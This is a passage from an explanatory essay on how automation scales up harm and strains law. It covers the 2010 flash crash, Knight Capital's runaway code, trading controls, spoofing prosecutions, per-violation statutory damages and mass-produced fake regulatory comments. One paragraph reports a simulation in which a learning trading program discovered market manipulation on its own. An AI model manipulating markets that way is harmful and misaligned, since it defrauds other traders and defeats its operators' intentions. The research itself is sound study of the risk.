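The 9% target was unsound because heavy trading didn't mean there were plenty of willing buyers. The high-frequency firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If firms reselling to each other push the volume to 20,000, the algorithm sells 1,800, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them. The fund sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, when a sale of that size had once taken it more than five hours with a mixture of people and software.

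The crash then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to switch off when prices moved too far, and around 2:45 a lot of them did. Each firm had a good reason to stop, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. Market makers had to quote a price even when they didn't want to trade, so the order books contained nominal quotes as low as one cent and as high as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled only those trades after the close, so an investor who had sold at half the earlier price got nothing back.

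The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares that afternoon, but its rule did not bind other exchanges. CME Group, which runs the E-Mini's exchange, says orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent just before 2:48, when the E-Mini was already recovering.

The five-second pause in the E-Mini seems to have worked much better, though the price might have recovered anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if traders had big news to absorb.

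### The argument over the cause

Nanex, a company that sells market data, disputed the joint report's emphasis on the mutual fund. It analysed the fund's trades and found that most came after the market had bottomed out, as *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) recounts. The joint report's figures fit this, since the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and therefore about 40,000 after it. But the first 35,000 still made up roughly two-fifths of all long-term sellers' net sales while the price was falling.

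High-frequency firms were also suspected of causing the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade, and concluded that these firms made the crash worse but didn't cause it. Just before a price moved, the firms tended to take the last contracts available at the old price, leaving slower traders with a worse price. This costs other traders a little in a calm market, but it speeds up the fall when nearly everyone is selling. The joint report drew partly on an early version of this analysis, so the two aren't independent.

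In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader whom the joint report had not mentioned and who worked from his parents' house in west London. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, or placing orders with the intent to cancel them. The large sell orders he spoofed on the day of the crash probably added to the pressure on prices, but he switched his program off a few minutes before the market reached its low, so it is hard to see him as the main cause.

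### Making the broker check every order

In November 2010 the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to apply their own automatic limits before an order reaches an exchange. Until then, some brokers let customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) calls brokers "gatekeepers to the financial markets" and describes their duties.

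A broker must set a credit or capital limit for each customer and for itself, and its system must reject orders that would exceed it. Suppose a customer has a limit of $10 million and $9.9 million in orders outstanding. If she sends another for $200,000, the system rejects it unless she first cancels enough of her other orders or the broker raises her limit. The system must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

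Software can check each extra order with almost no extra work, so a million orders don't swamp a control like this the way a million complaints swamp an agency. The control can stop a bad order before anyone finds out whether it came from fraud, a typing mistake or a faulty program. A similar cap could apply to an AI agent that spends money.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the system's servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody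 checked the work.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. So when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began to fill orders and kept trading after they were filled. If a customer wanted 100 shares, the server would buy 100, then another 100, and so on.

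Knight's system made over four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

People at Knight had several chances to stop it. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

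The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the Market Access Rule. That is less than 3% of what the fault had already cost the company. Outside investors had rescued Knight within days of the fault, and it merged with a competitor the next year. A larger fine probably would not have made Knight more careful, since it already stood to lose nearly everything.

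The rule had applied to Knight since 2011, and Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. In those reviews, Knight mostly checked that existing controls worked and did not ask whether SMARS could go wrong. An automatic limit works only if someone has built and connected it properly, and regulators may not discover a gap until it is already causing large losses. The SEC thought a written requirement that a second person check the installation could have prevented the episode.

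### Price bands, pauses and what they do

A broker's limits apply to one firm's orders, but in the flash crash many firms' reasonable decisions combined to cause a disaster. Exchanges therefore also have controls that apply to all traders at once. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial in which all American exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. The trial fixed the lack of coordination between exchanges, but a single mistaken trade could trigger a pause.

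Since 2013, price bands have prevented most such trades. For shares in large companies, the band normally extends 5% on either side of the average price over the past five minutes. If that average is $20, nobody can trade below $19 or above $21. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. A crash that lasts only a second or two ends before a pause can begin, but the band still limits how far the price can fall.

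Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all shares. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it for another 15, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of normal trading. An older version in force during the 2010 flash crash had higher thresholds and didn't trigger.

The evidence on halts is mixed, partly because nobody can observe the same day without one. The 7% breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group that included the exchanges later concluded that the halts had calmed the market, though the exchanges were judging their own system. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to show that the prospect of a halt can also cause selling. As the price nears the threshold,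 people who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell early, which makes the halt more likely.

Trading halts may have encouraged selling in China in January 2016. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market crossed both thresholds on the first trading day of the year. It crossed them again three days later, which ended the session within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the rules that evening. The thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

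The American price bands worked poorly on 24 August 2015. Share prices dropped sharply at the opening, and the bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which investors can trade like shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. With so many pauses, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth or be sure of completing both halves of the trade. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, although the index was down only about 5%.

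The bands also hindered the recovery. When a fund reopened at far too low a price, the new band formed around that price, so a rise toward the correct value could trigger another pause. The exchanges later changed their reopening procedures to allow more time and wider limits when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance. Kirilenko and colleagues had recommended short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, and this evidence suggests that the reopening matters as much as the pause.

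### Testing, kill switches and Citigroup's basket

In the United States, an SEC regulation from 2014 requires exchanges and other central parts of the market to test their systems, plan for failures and report serious ones. It doesn't cover most brokers. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

European rules go further, and since January 2018 they have applied directly to firms that trade with algorithms. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after substantial changes, and must monitor its trading in real time. It must also have a kill function that can cancel all its outstanding orders on every exchange at once. Knight's engineers spent 45 minutes looking for a fault while the orders kept flowing. A kill function would have let them stop the orders before looking for the fault, if someone had been willing to use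 it.

The 2018 rules also made exchanges cap each member's order-to-trade ratio. A firm that sends 1,000 orders and completes ten trades has a ratio of about 100 to one. The cap protects an exchange's computers from overload and makes some abusive strategies harder. But honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, so a strict cap could drive away the firms that keep a market liquid. Exchanges that compete for business also have a reason to set a loose cap, which leaves plenty of room for abuse.

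Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022 tested such controls in Britain, which had kept the European rules after leaving the EU. A London trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of the sale outright. For the remaining $189 billion, a window popped up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked past them, and the order went to an algorithm that was supposed to spread the sale over the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes later. Share prices fell across Europe, and the main Swedish index briefly dropped by about 8%.

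| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automatic block | stopped $255 billion |
| Pop-up warnings | trader overrode them |
| Algorithm that spreads sales over the day | sold less than 1% of what it received |
| Real-time monitoring | too slow to stop the sale before the trader did |

Controls that required no human decision prevented most of the harm in this case. The algorithm's slow pace also helped, though it was part of how the algorithm traded and not a safety measure. Blocking any basket above a set total value, such as $1 billion, would have prevented the error completely. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in 2024 and criticised it for not having such a block.

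### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Investigators needed almost five months to explain 36 minutes of trading during the crash of 6 May 2010, because they had to combine records from many exchanges and firms. The SEC proposed a single database 20 days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. The exchanges did not finish building it until July 2024.

The Consolidated Audit Trail records the creation of every order for American shares and options, any changes to it, and its execution or cancellation. It also gives each customer a code, so if someone places a real order through one broker and cancels misleading ones through another, an investigator can see that they all came from the same customer. The database should make manipulation more likely to be detected, but it doesn't stop any trade.

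The Consolidated Audit Trail was built for machine-scale trading, but it has struggled with the growth in volume and has become much bigger and more expensive than planned. The SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The plan allowed for 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the system recorded 154 trillion events, an average of more than 600 billion each trading day. Automated quoting is a large part of the increase, since the median number of options quotes a day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

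The exchanges' budget for 2026 was about $156 million. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that in March the SEC approved further cost cuts, including keeping data for a shorter time. The company that runs the system expected these cuts to save $55 million to $73 million a year, according to Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*.

Privacy has been the other main dispute. The original design included customers' names, addresses and social security numbers, and the head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC dropped social security numbers in 2020 and stopped collecting names and addresses in January 2026. Investigators can still follow a customer's trades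 by code, but must ask a broker who the customer is. That adds a manual step to each investigation, though only for people whose trading has already raised a question. The extra step seems worthwhile to avoid keeping the names of millions of investors in one place.

There is also a dispute over who pays. Exchanges and brokers have paid so far, but in 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to divide the costs, and opponents challenged the replacement order in March 2026. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, the brokers' trade group SIFMA blames cost overruns on how the exchanges govern the system.

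According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC proposed on 20 November 2026 to take over the database from 29 exchanges and associations and pay for it with money from Congress. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. Brokers and exchanges would still have to report substantially the same data. The change might control costs better, but the SEC could end up with a fixed budget while the amount of data grows, because industry fees can rise with trading volume, whereas money from Congress rises only if Congress votes for it.

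### Spoofing, and how to prove what a trader meant

Suppose a spoofer wants to buy 100 shares cheaply in the order book above. He places a small, genuine order to buy at $19.97 and then several huge orders to sell at $20.05. Other traders see what looks like a wave of selling and lower their prices until someone sells to him at $19.97. He then cancels the huge orders and does the same in reverse to sell his shares at a profit.

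In 2010 Congress banned spoofing in futures markets, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Intent is hard to prove because a single cancelled order is almost no evidence of it.

Michael Coscia was the first person criminally convicted under this ban. He used two computer programs to spoof futures markets for about ten weeks in 2011 and made roughly $1.4 million. Exchange records showed that on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders led to trades, but only 0.08% of his large ones did. A trader who wanted both kinds filled would be unlikely to get such a pattern over so many orders. The programmer also testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would act as decoys. The jury convicted him in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict two years later.

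The JPMorgan case was much larger. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $920 million over its traders' spoofing in precious metals and government bond futures, which involved hundreds of thousands of orders over about eight years. Order data let investigators treat years of trading as a single pattern and charge the bank once, without proving what a trader had meant by each order. Former traders who cooperated with prosecutors helped explain the pattern. Both cases relied on the futures exchanges' own records because the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC uses for similar investigations, covers only shares and options.

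If a trading system learns its own strategy, neither kind of human evidence may exist. The order data might look just like Coscia's, with no programmer who could testify about decoys. For *Can an AI Perform Market Manipulation at Its Own Discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta built a simulated market and let a learning program search for the most profitable way to trade in it. The program arrived at market manipulation, although Mizuta had not told it to. A simulation is much simpler than a real exchange, but the result shows why the problem is more than theoretical.

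A prosecutor might still win by showing that managers noticed the pattern and let it continue, and a regulator could penalise a firm for poor supervision without proving spoofing. Under European law, regulators can also fine a firm for orders that give, or are likely to give, a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, whether or not anyone intended to mislead. This rule covers a system that has learned to spoof, but it also puts more pressure on honest firms to justify trading that merely looks suspicious.

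### Losses larger than the firm

The legal scholar Yesha Yadav argues in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that none of the usual legal standards suits algorithmic trading. Intent is hard to find in software that acts by itself. Negligence is hard to judge because a careful firm's algorithm can still go wrong when it interacts with other algorithms. Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, could drive useful firms out of the market.

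She also points out that a trading firm can cause losses far larger than it could pay. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again, though in this industry the violator is easy to find. Suppose a firm with $50 million has a 1% chance each year of an error that would cost other people $500 million. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the firm can lose no more than its $50 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000. It would therefore turn down a $1 million safety system that removed the risk, even though it would be well worth the money to everyone else.

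Limits that act before a trade help because they don't depend on what the firm can pay later. A capital limit keeps a firm's own positions within its means, but it doesn't cap the losses of people who trade at the distorted prices. During Knight's 45 minutes of erroneous trading, the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Some investors got better prices as a result and others got worse ones. The $12 million penalty was small compared with the billions of dollars of shares traded.

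## Penalties counted per violation when violations run to millions

Unlike Knight Capital's fine, some penalties grow with the number of violations, and a machine can produce millions of them. The main example is statutory damages, a sum fixed by law for each violation and owed without proof of actual loss. In 2019, a weight-loss company became liable for $925 million in statutory damages for its prerecorded phone calls.

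### Why the law fixes a sum

A woman who gets an illegal recorded call loses perhaps a minute of her time. If she could sue only for that loss, she would not bother. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets her sue for $500 per call, which makes a claim worth an afternoon in court. Senator Ernest Hollings, the Act's sponsor, said he hoped people would bring these cases in small claims courts without a lawyer.

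The fixed sum also makes up for violations that go unpunished. If an illegal call does $1 of harm and one recipient in 500 sues, a caller who pays $500 per suit pays an average of $1 per call, which matches the harm.

That reasoning assumes that only a small fraction of victims will claim. In a class action, one plaintiff sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, so the caller may have to pay for all 500 calls, or $250,000 for $500 of harm. Judge Tallman's Ninth Circuit opinion in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022) cites an earlier court's observation that class actions and fixed sums both exist partly to encourage lawsuits. Together they can push the total far beyond the victims' losses.

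### 1,850,440 calls

ViSalus sold weight-loss products through members and phoned former members with special offers. Its staff placed the calls at first, but by 2015 it had a system that could make tens of thousands of calls at the push of a button. Lori Wakefield, who had left in 2013, got five recorded messages in April 2015 and sued on behalf of everyone who had received such calls.

In 2019 a jury found that ViSalus had made 1,850,440 illegal calls. At $500 per call, the damages came to $925,220,000. The judge could have tripled them to nearly $2.8 billion if the violations were willful, but declined (Grande, 2019, *$925M High Enough For ViSalus Robocall Damages*).

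The seriousness of the breach is debatable. The people ViSalus called had given it their numbers, which could count as consent until October 2013. After that, the FCC's rules required a written disclosure that the company's forms lacked. About two months after the verdict, the FCC retroactively excused ViSalus from this requirement, as it had already done for nine other businesses. But ViSalus had told the court it would not argue consent, so the waiver came too late to help. On the other hand, Wakefield had cancelled her membership two years before the calls, and she probably objected more to being called than to the missing disclosure.

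### A fingerprint scan at every shift

The total also depends on what counts as one violation. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint or face scan. A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

The hamburger chain White Castle had its employees scan a finger to see their pay stubs and use its computers. Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager, sued because the company had done this for years without the consent the Act required. White Castle argued that it could have violated the Act only once per employee, at the first scan after the Act took effect. Cothron argued that every scan was a new violation, and in 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court agreed with her 4–3 in *Cothron v. White Castle*.

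White Castle estimated that the ruling could make it liable for more than $17 billion to up to 9,500 current and former employees. That is about $1.8 million per employee, or roughly 1,800 scans at $1,000 each. At $1,000 per employee instead of per scan, the total would be $9.5 million.

The number of scans is a poor measure of the harm. White Castle already had an employee's fingerprint after the first scan, so it learned almost nothing new about her from the thousandth. The court's majority said judges could award less than the full amount and suggested the legislature reconsider the law. In August 2024 Illinois amended the Act so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same fingerprint in the same way. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, almost exactly the per-person figure.

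### Ten thousand songs and half a million books

Copyright law counts the works infringed, not the copies, so a song shared a million times can count as one. This keeps total penalties down, but they can still be very large when a defendant is liable for infringing many works.

The music companies' case against Cox covered 10,017 works. The jury found that Cox had acted willfully, which allowed an award of $750 to $150,000 per work, according to the Congressional Research Service. The total could have been anywhere from about $7.5 million to $1.5 billion. The jury chose about $99,830 per work, or $1 billion. Cox did not have to pay because the Supreme Court held that it was not liable, not because the sum was too large.

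The AI company Anthropic faced a similar calculation over many more works, having downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training AI on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a library from pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' class action over the downloads, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, before it went to trial.

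The class was limited to books whose owners had registered the copyright in time, which left 482,460 works. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that statutory damages could range from $200 to $150,000 per work.

| Sum per work | Where the figure comes from | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
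| $200 | minimum for an innocent infringer | $96 million |
| $750 | ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| about $3,100 | settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The authors could also have lost and received nothing. In the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), their lawyers at Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser pointed out that Anthropic might have persuaded a jury that it was an innocent infringer, or won on fair use. They also cited research finding that $750 per work is the most common award in copyright cases.

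Some authors objected that the $1.5 billion settlement was far too small when the law allowed $150,000 per work. The court answered that a verdict of many billions might not survive a challenge to its size. Doubt about whether a huge award would stand can therefore reduce what victims receive even if no court cuts an award, because it makes a smaller settlement more attractive.

Copyright owners claimed 91.3% of the works, a very high share for a class action. After legal fees and other costs, about $3,127 remains for each claimed work, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Authors whose publishers still hold the rights typically get half. As of November 2026, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November, according to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

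### What a court can do about the total

The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits the size of penalties. The Supreme Court set the test for statutory penalties in 1919, in a case about a railway that had overcharged passengers by 66 cents and had to pay $75. A penalty is unconstitutional only if it is "so severe and oppressive" as to be wholly out of proportion to the offence and obviously unreasonable. The Court upheld the $75, partly because a railway has "numberless opportunities" to overcharge people.

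In the ViSalus case, the Ninth Circuit held that this test can apply to the total penalty as well as to the amount per violation. A large number of actual violations can now be a reason to reduce a penalty, even though the large number of possible violations had helped justify the railway's. The court told the trial judge to consider, among other things, how blameworthy ViSalus was and whether its violations were technical. It stressed that a total would very rarely be unconstitutional if the amount per violation was constitutional.

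American courts disagree about whether to consider the sum per violation or the total. According to the Congressional Research Service, some appeals courts have suggested that only the sum per violation matters. The Eighth Circuit looked at the total in 2019, when it approved cutting damages for calls promoting a film from $1.6 billion to $32 million, or $10 per call. *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at $91 Million in Statutory Damages* (Inside Class Actions, 2024) describes a case in which a trial judge reduced an award from $91 million to $8.3 million. The appeals court sent the case back because he had used a test meant for punitive damages.

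When the ViSalus case returned to the trial court, the judge postponed the constitutional question and ordered a claims process. He reasoned that if 15% or less of the money was claimed, the award would probably raise no constitutional concern. Some or all of the unclaimed money could go back to ViSalus. Klotz (2024), in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*, objects that the judge never explained why 15%, or $139 million, would be acceptable.

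The possible approaches give very different totals for the same calls. The per-person row assumes that each person received four calls, the number for which the trial court compensated Wakefield.

| Rule applied to ViSalus's 1,850,440 calls | Total |
|---|---|
| $500 per call, tripled | $2.8 billion |
| $500 per call | $925 million |
| $500 per person | $231 million |
| $500 per call, but only 15% claimed | $139 million |
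| $10 per call, as in the film case | $18.5 million |
| Cap from the federal debt-collection law | $500,000 at most |

A good limit on penalties would deter large companies from breaking the law on purpose without destroying a firm over a technical breach. Due process review can prevent a ruinous penalty, but only after a trial and often an appeal, and most defendants settle long before then. Large violators still risk heavy penalties under due process review, though neither side can predict how heavy.

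Giving judges discretion over the amount fits both aims better, since a judge can treat a missing disclosure differently from a deliberate fraud. The drawback is again unpredictability. The Cox jury could choose any figure from the minimum to 200 times the minimum. Judges also have discretion only where the statute allows it, and the robocall law sets a minimum of $500 per call. Discretion could matter a good deal under the Take It Down Act, where a platform that missed the deadline for 10,000 pictures could face penalties of up to $531 million.

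The penalty per violation can also be much lower than $500 and still deter, if enforcers catch nearly every violation. The swindler in the robocall example took in only half a cent per call, so he would stop if he expected to pay $10 for each one.

### What a legislature can do

Congress has sometimes capped the total. In a class action under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a debt collector owes the class no more than $500,000 or 1% of its net worth, whichever is less. A collector worth $10 million risks $100,000, but one worth $1 billion risks only $500,000. Once a collector reaches the cap, another million violations add nothing to what it owes in that case. A cap that keeps rising with the company's size, like Ofcom's 10% of worldwide revenue, still matters to large firms.

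Counting violations per person, as Illinois now does, works well when the first violation does most of the harm, so it suits fingerprints better than phone calls. If ViSalus owed each person $500 however often it called, it would have no financial reason to stop after the first call, even though each further call would annoy the person again.

Limits on class actions reduce totals the most, but they also defeat much of the purpose of fixed sums. New York's procedural law, for example, generally bars class actions for statutory minimum damages in its own courts. If one in a thousand of ViSalus's calls had led to an individual claim, the company would have owed about $925,000. It could probably have afforded that, but so could a much larger company that broke the law deliberately.

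The Supreme Court limited class actions more selectively in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), holding that every class member who seeks damages must have suffered a concrete harm. TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 class members as possible terrorists in their credit files, but only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover damages for the false flag. The ruling helps a firm whose violations caused no concrete harm, but it did not help ViSalus, because the Ninth Circuit considers an unwanted call harm enough.

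### When a machine finds the violations

A class action adds up violations after they happen, but software can also detect each one as it occurs. Police see very few of the drivers who speed, and the fines reflect that. If cars or cameras record every speeding driver, the expected penalty rises even if the fine stays the same.

For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti recorded a car's speed throughout an hour-long commute and gave the readings and the speed limits to 52 programmers. Each programmer, working alone, wrote software to issue tickets for the trip. The researchers told one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent, and gave a third group a detailed specification that had passed a legal review.

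The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Programs that followed the letter of the law averaged hundreds of tickets for this single trip, while those that followed its intent averaged a few. The third group's results varied less, but the programmers still didn't all agree.

Much of the difference came from how violations were counted, the question that divided the judges in the White Castle case. If a driver stays slightly above the limit for five minutes, software that checks once a second can count one violation or 300. At $100 per violation, the fine is either $100 or $30,000. A police officer never has to decide this, because he stops the car once. The programmers had no legal training, and a real city would test its software before fining anyone. But the city would still have to choose how to count, and traffic laws written for police officers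 may not specify which method is right.

Traffic cameras forced many places to change their procedures as well as their fines. Traditionally, an officer identified the driver, who could contest the charge in court, and a conviction could add points to the driver's licence. Cameras catch far more violations than traffic courts can handle, and a photograph of a number plate doesn't show who was driving. Many American states and cities therefore made camera tickets civil violations. The car's registered owner owes a small fixed fine but gets no points, and can contest the ticket by mail or at a short hearing.

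New York City's speed cameras issue millions of tickets a year. Each fine is $50, and the city only tickets cars going more than 10 miles an hour over the limit. This tolerance replaces some of the discretion of an officer who lets a minor offence go, and the small fine makes sense because a camera is much more likely than an officer to catch a speeding driver. The system is close to the quick, predictable punishment that Kleiman favoured.

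This efficiency weakens protection for people who did nothing wrong. An owner who lent her car to a friend may have to pay his speeding fine. Small fines also do little to stop the worst offenders. Some New York drivers have collected more than a hundred camera tickets in a year and kept driving, and others hide or fake their plates so the cameras can't identify them.

### Do huge totals work?

The main argument against reducing these totals is that a large company may not notice anything smaller. Verkada's record penalty for illegal marketing emails came to about ten cents per message, which a company can treat as a business expense. By contrast, The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* predicted that the settlement's size would get the AI industry's attention. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*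 (2026) likewise presents the settlement as proof that industrial-scale piracy is expensive.

There is some evidence that per-violation penalties can change a company's behavior. In 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and users in Illinois over face recognition. Later that year Facebook shut the system down and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. The company cited wider public concerns and uncertain regulation, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive, but the threat of paying $1,000 or more for each of millions of users gave Facebook a strong reason to act.

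Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement may deter this kind of piracy, even though it was far below the $72 billion maximum and less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors valued the company in September 2025. A company deciding whether to pirate a book would do better to compare the settlement of $3,100 per book with the price of a copy, which is usually well under $100. If it expects to get caught, buying is much cheaper.

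Very large totals also push companies to settle cases they might have won. Klotz, who works for a law firm that represents businesses, says defendants often feel forced to settle even when they broke the law by accident and did little harm. He has an interest in saying so, but the incentive is real. A company with a 10% chance of losing $925 million has an expected loss of $92.5 million, so it may rationally pay tens of millions to settle a case it will probably win.

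Huge total penalties do nothing about violators nobody can find, and little about those who can't pay. If a robocaller with $50,000 made as many illegal calls as ViSalus did, penalties of $500 per call would take all his money after the first hundred, and the other 1,850,340 calls would cost him nothing.

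## Public comments and court filings produced in bulk

American agencies must consider public comments on proposed regulations, and courts must deal with every properly filed lawsuit. Neither procedure needed a limit on volume while a person had to write each submission. As with false copyright notices and poor abuse reports, automation now strains the people who have to read the submissions. But an extra comment or lawsuit, unlike an extra robocall, can be something the law is meant to encourage.

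### Reasons, not votes

A federal agency that wants to make or repeal a rule normally publishes a proposal, takes comments for a month or more, and then explains its decision. It must answer the significant points people raise, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignores one. The number of comments on each side has no legal weight. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014*, agencies must rely on substantive comments and not treat them as "votes".

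Suppose 10,000 people send a form letter opposing a new rule on hospital ventilators, and one nurse explains that the alarm the rule requires would fail in a power cut. The agency has to address the nurse's point, but it can answer the 10,000 letters together in a sentence.

### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. Reading them at one minute each would have taken about 367,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 180 people.

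New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated and concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million public comments were fake, according to *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), an Associated Press article on her report.

| Source | Position | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign paid for by Broadband for America, an industry group | for repeal | more than 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | against repeal | more than 7.7 million |
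| A group James's office could not identify | against repeal | more than 1.6 million |

Unlike the 19-year-old, who used software and made-up identities, the industry campaign used the names of real people. Broadband for America spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per fake comment, and much of the work went to lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details and sell them. They were supposed to recruit supporters with advertisements and prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all of them invented the responses.

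One advertising firm claimed to have signed up more than 1.5 million people. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from records stolen and dumped online in 2016, and most of the rest from comments it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

Three companies agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million, and three more agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023). One of the latter three, Lead ID, paid $30,000 after fabricating responses for 1.5 million people in this campaign and more than half a million in others. Its payment came to about 1.5 cents per person. James's office found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but it concluded that the broadband companies had not broken New York law because it had no evidence that they knew of the fraud.

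### How much harm the fakes did

The fake comments probably didn't change the FCC's decision. Its chairman had announced his plan before most of the comments arrived, and the fake comments against repeal slightly outnumbered those in favour. The commission's final order refused to delay the repeal over suspicious comments "on which the Commission did not rely" (quoted in Decker, *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal*). The FCC had an obvious interest in saying this, but a comment that only states support or opposition gives an agency little to rely on anyway.

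The campaign also had a political purpose. According to internal documents, it aimed to give the chairman "volume and intellectual cover". The same effort sent half a million fake letters to Congress, whose members do care how many voters support a position.

The companies also harmed the people whose names they used, by attaching those names to political opinions in a public record. When people complained, the FCC invited them to file a statement that the comment was false. This was again per-incident enforcement, and it depended on each of several million people finding out that their name had been used.

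False identities can also mislead an agency about facts. The agency can judge an argument without knowing who made it, but how far it can trust a fisherman's statement that a rule would close his harbour depends on whether he is a real person.

### The emails to Southern California's air regulator

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, rejected rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that the board voted 7–5 after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments, which a spokesperson called "an unusually high number".

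A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant has taken credit for the campaign.

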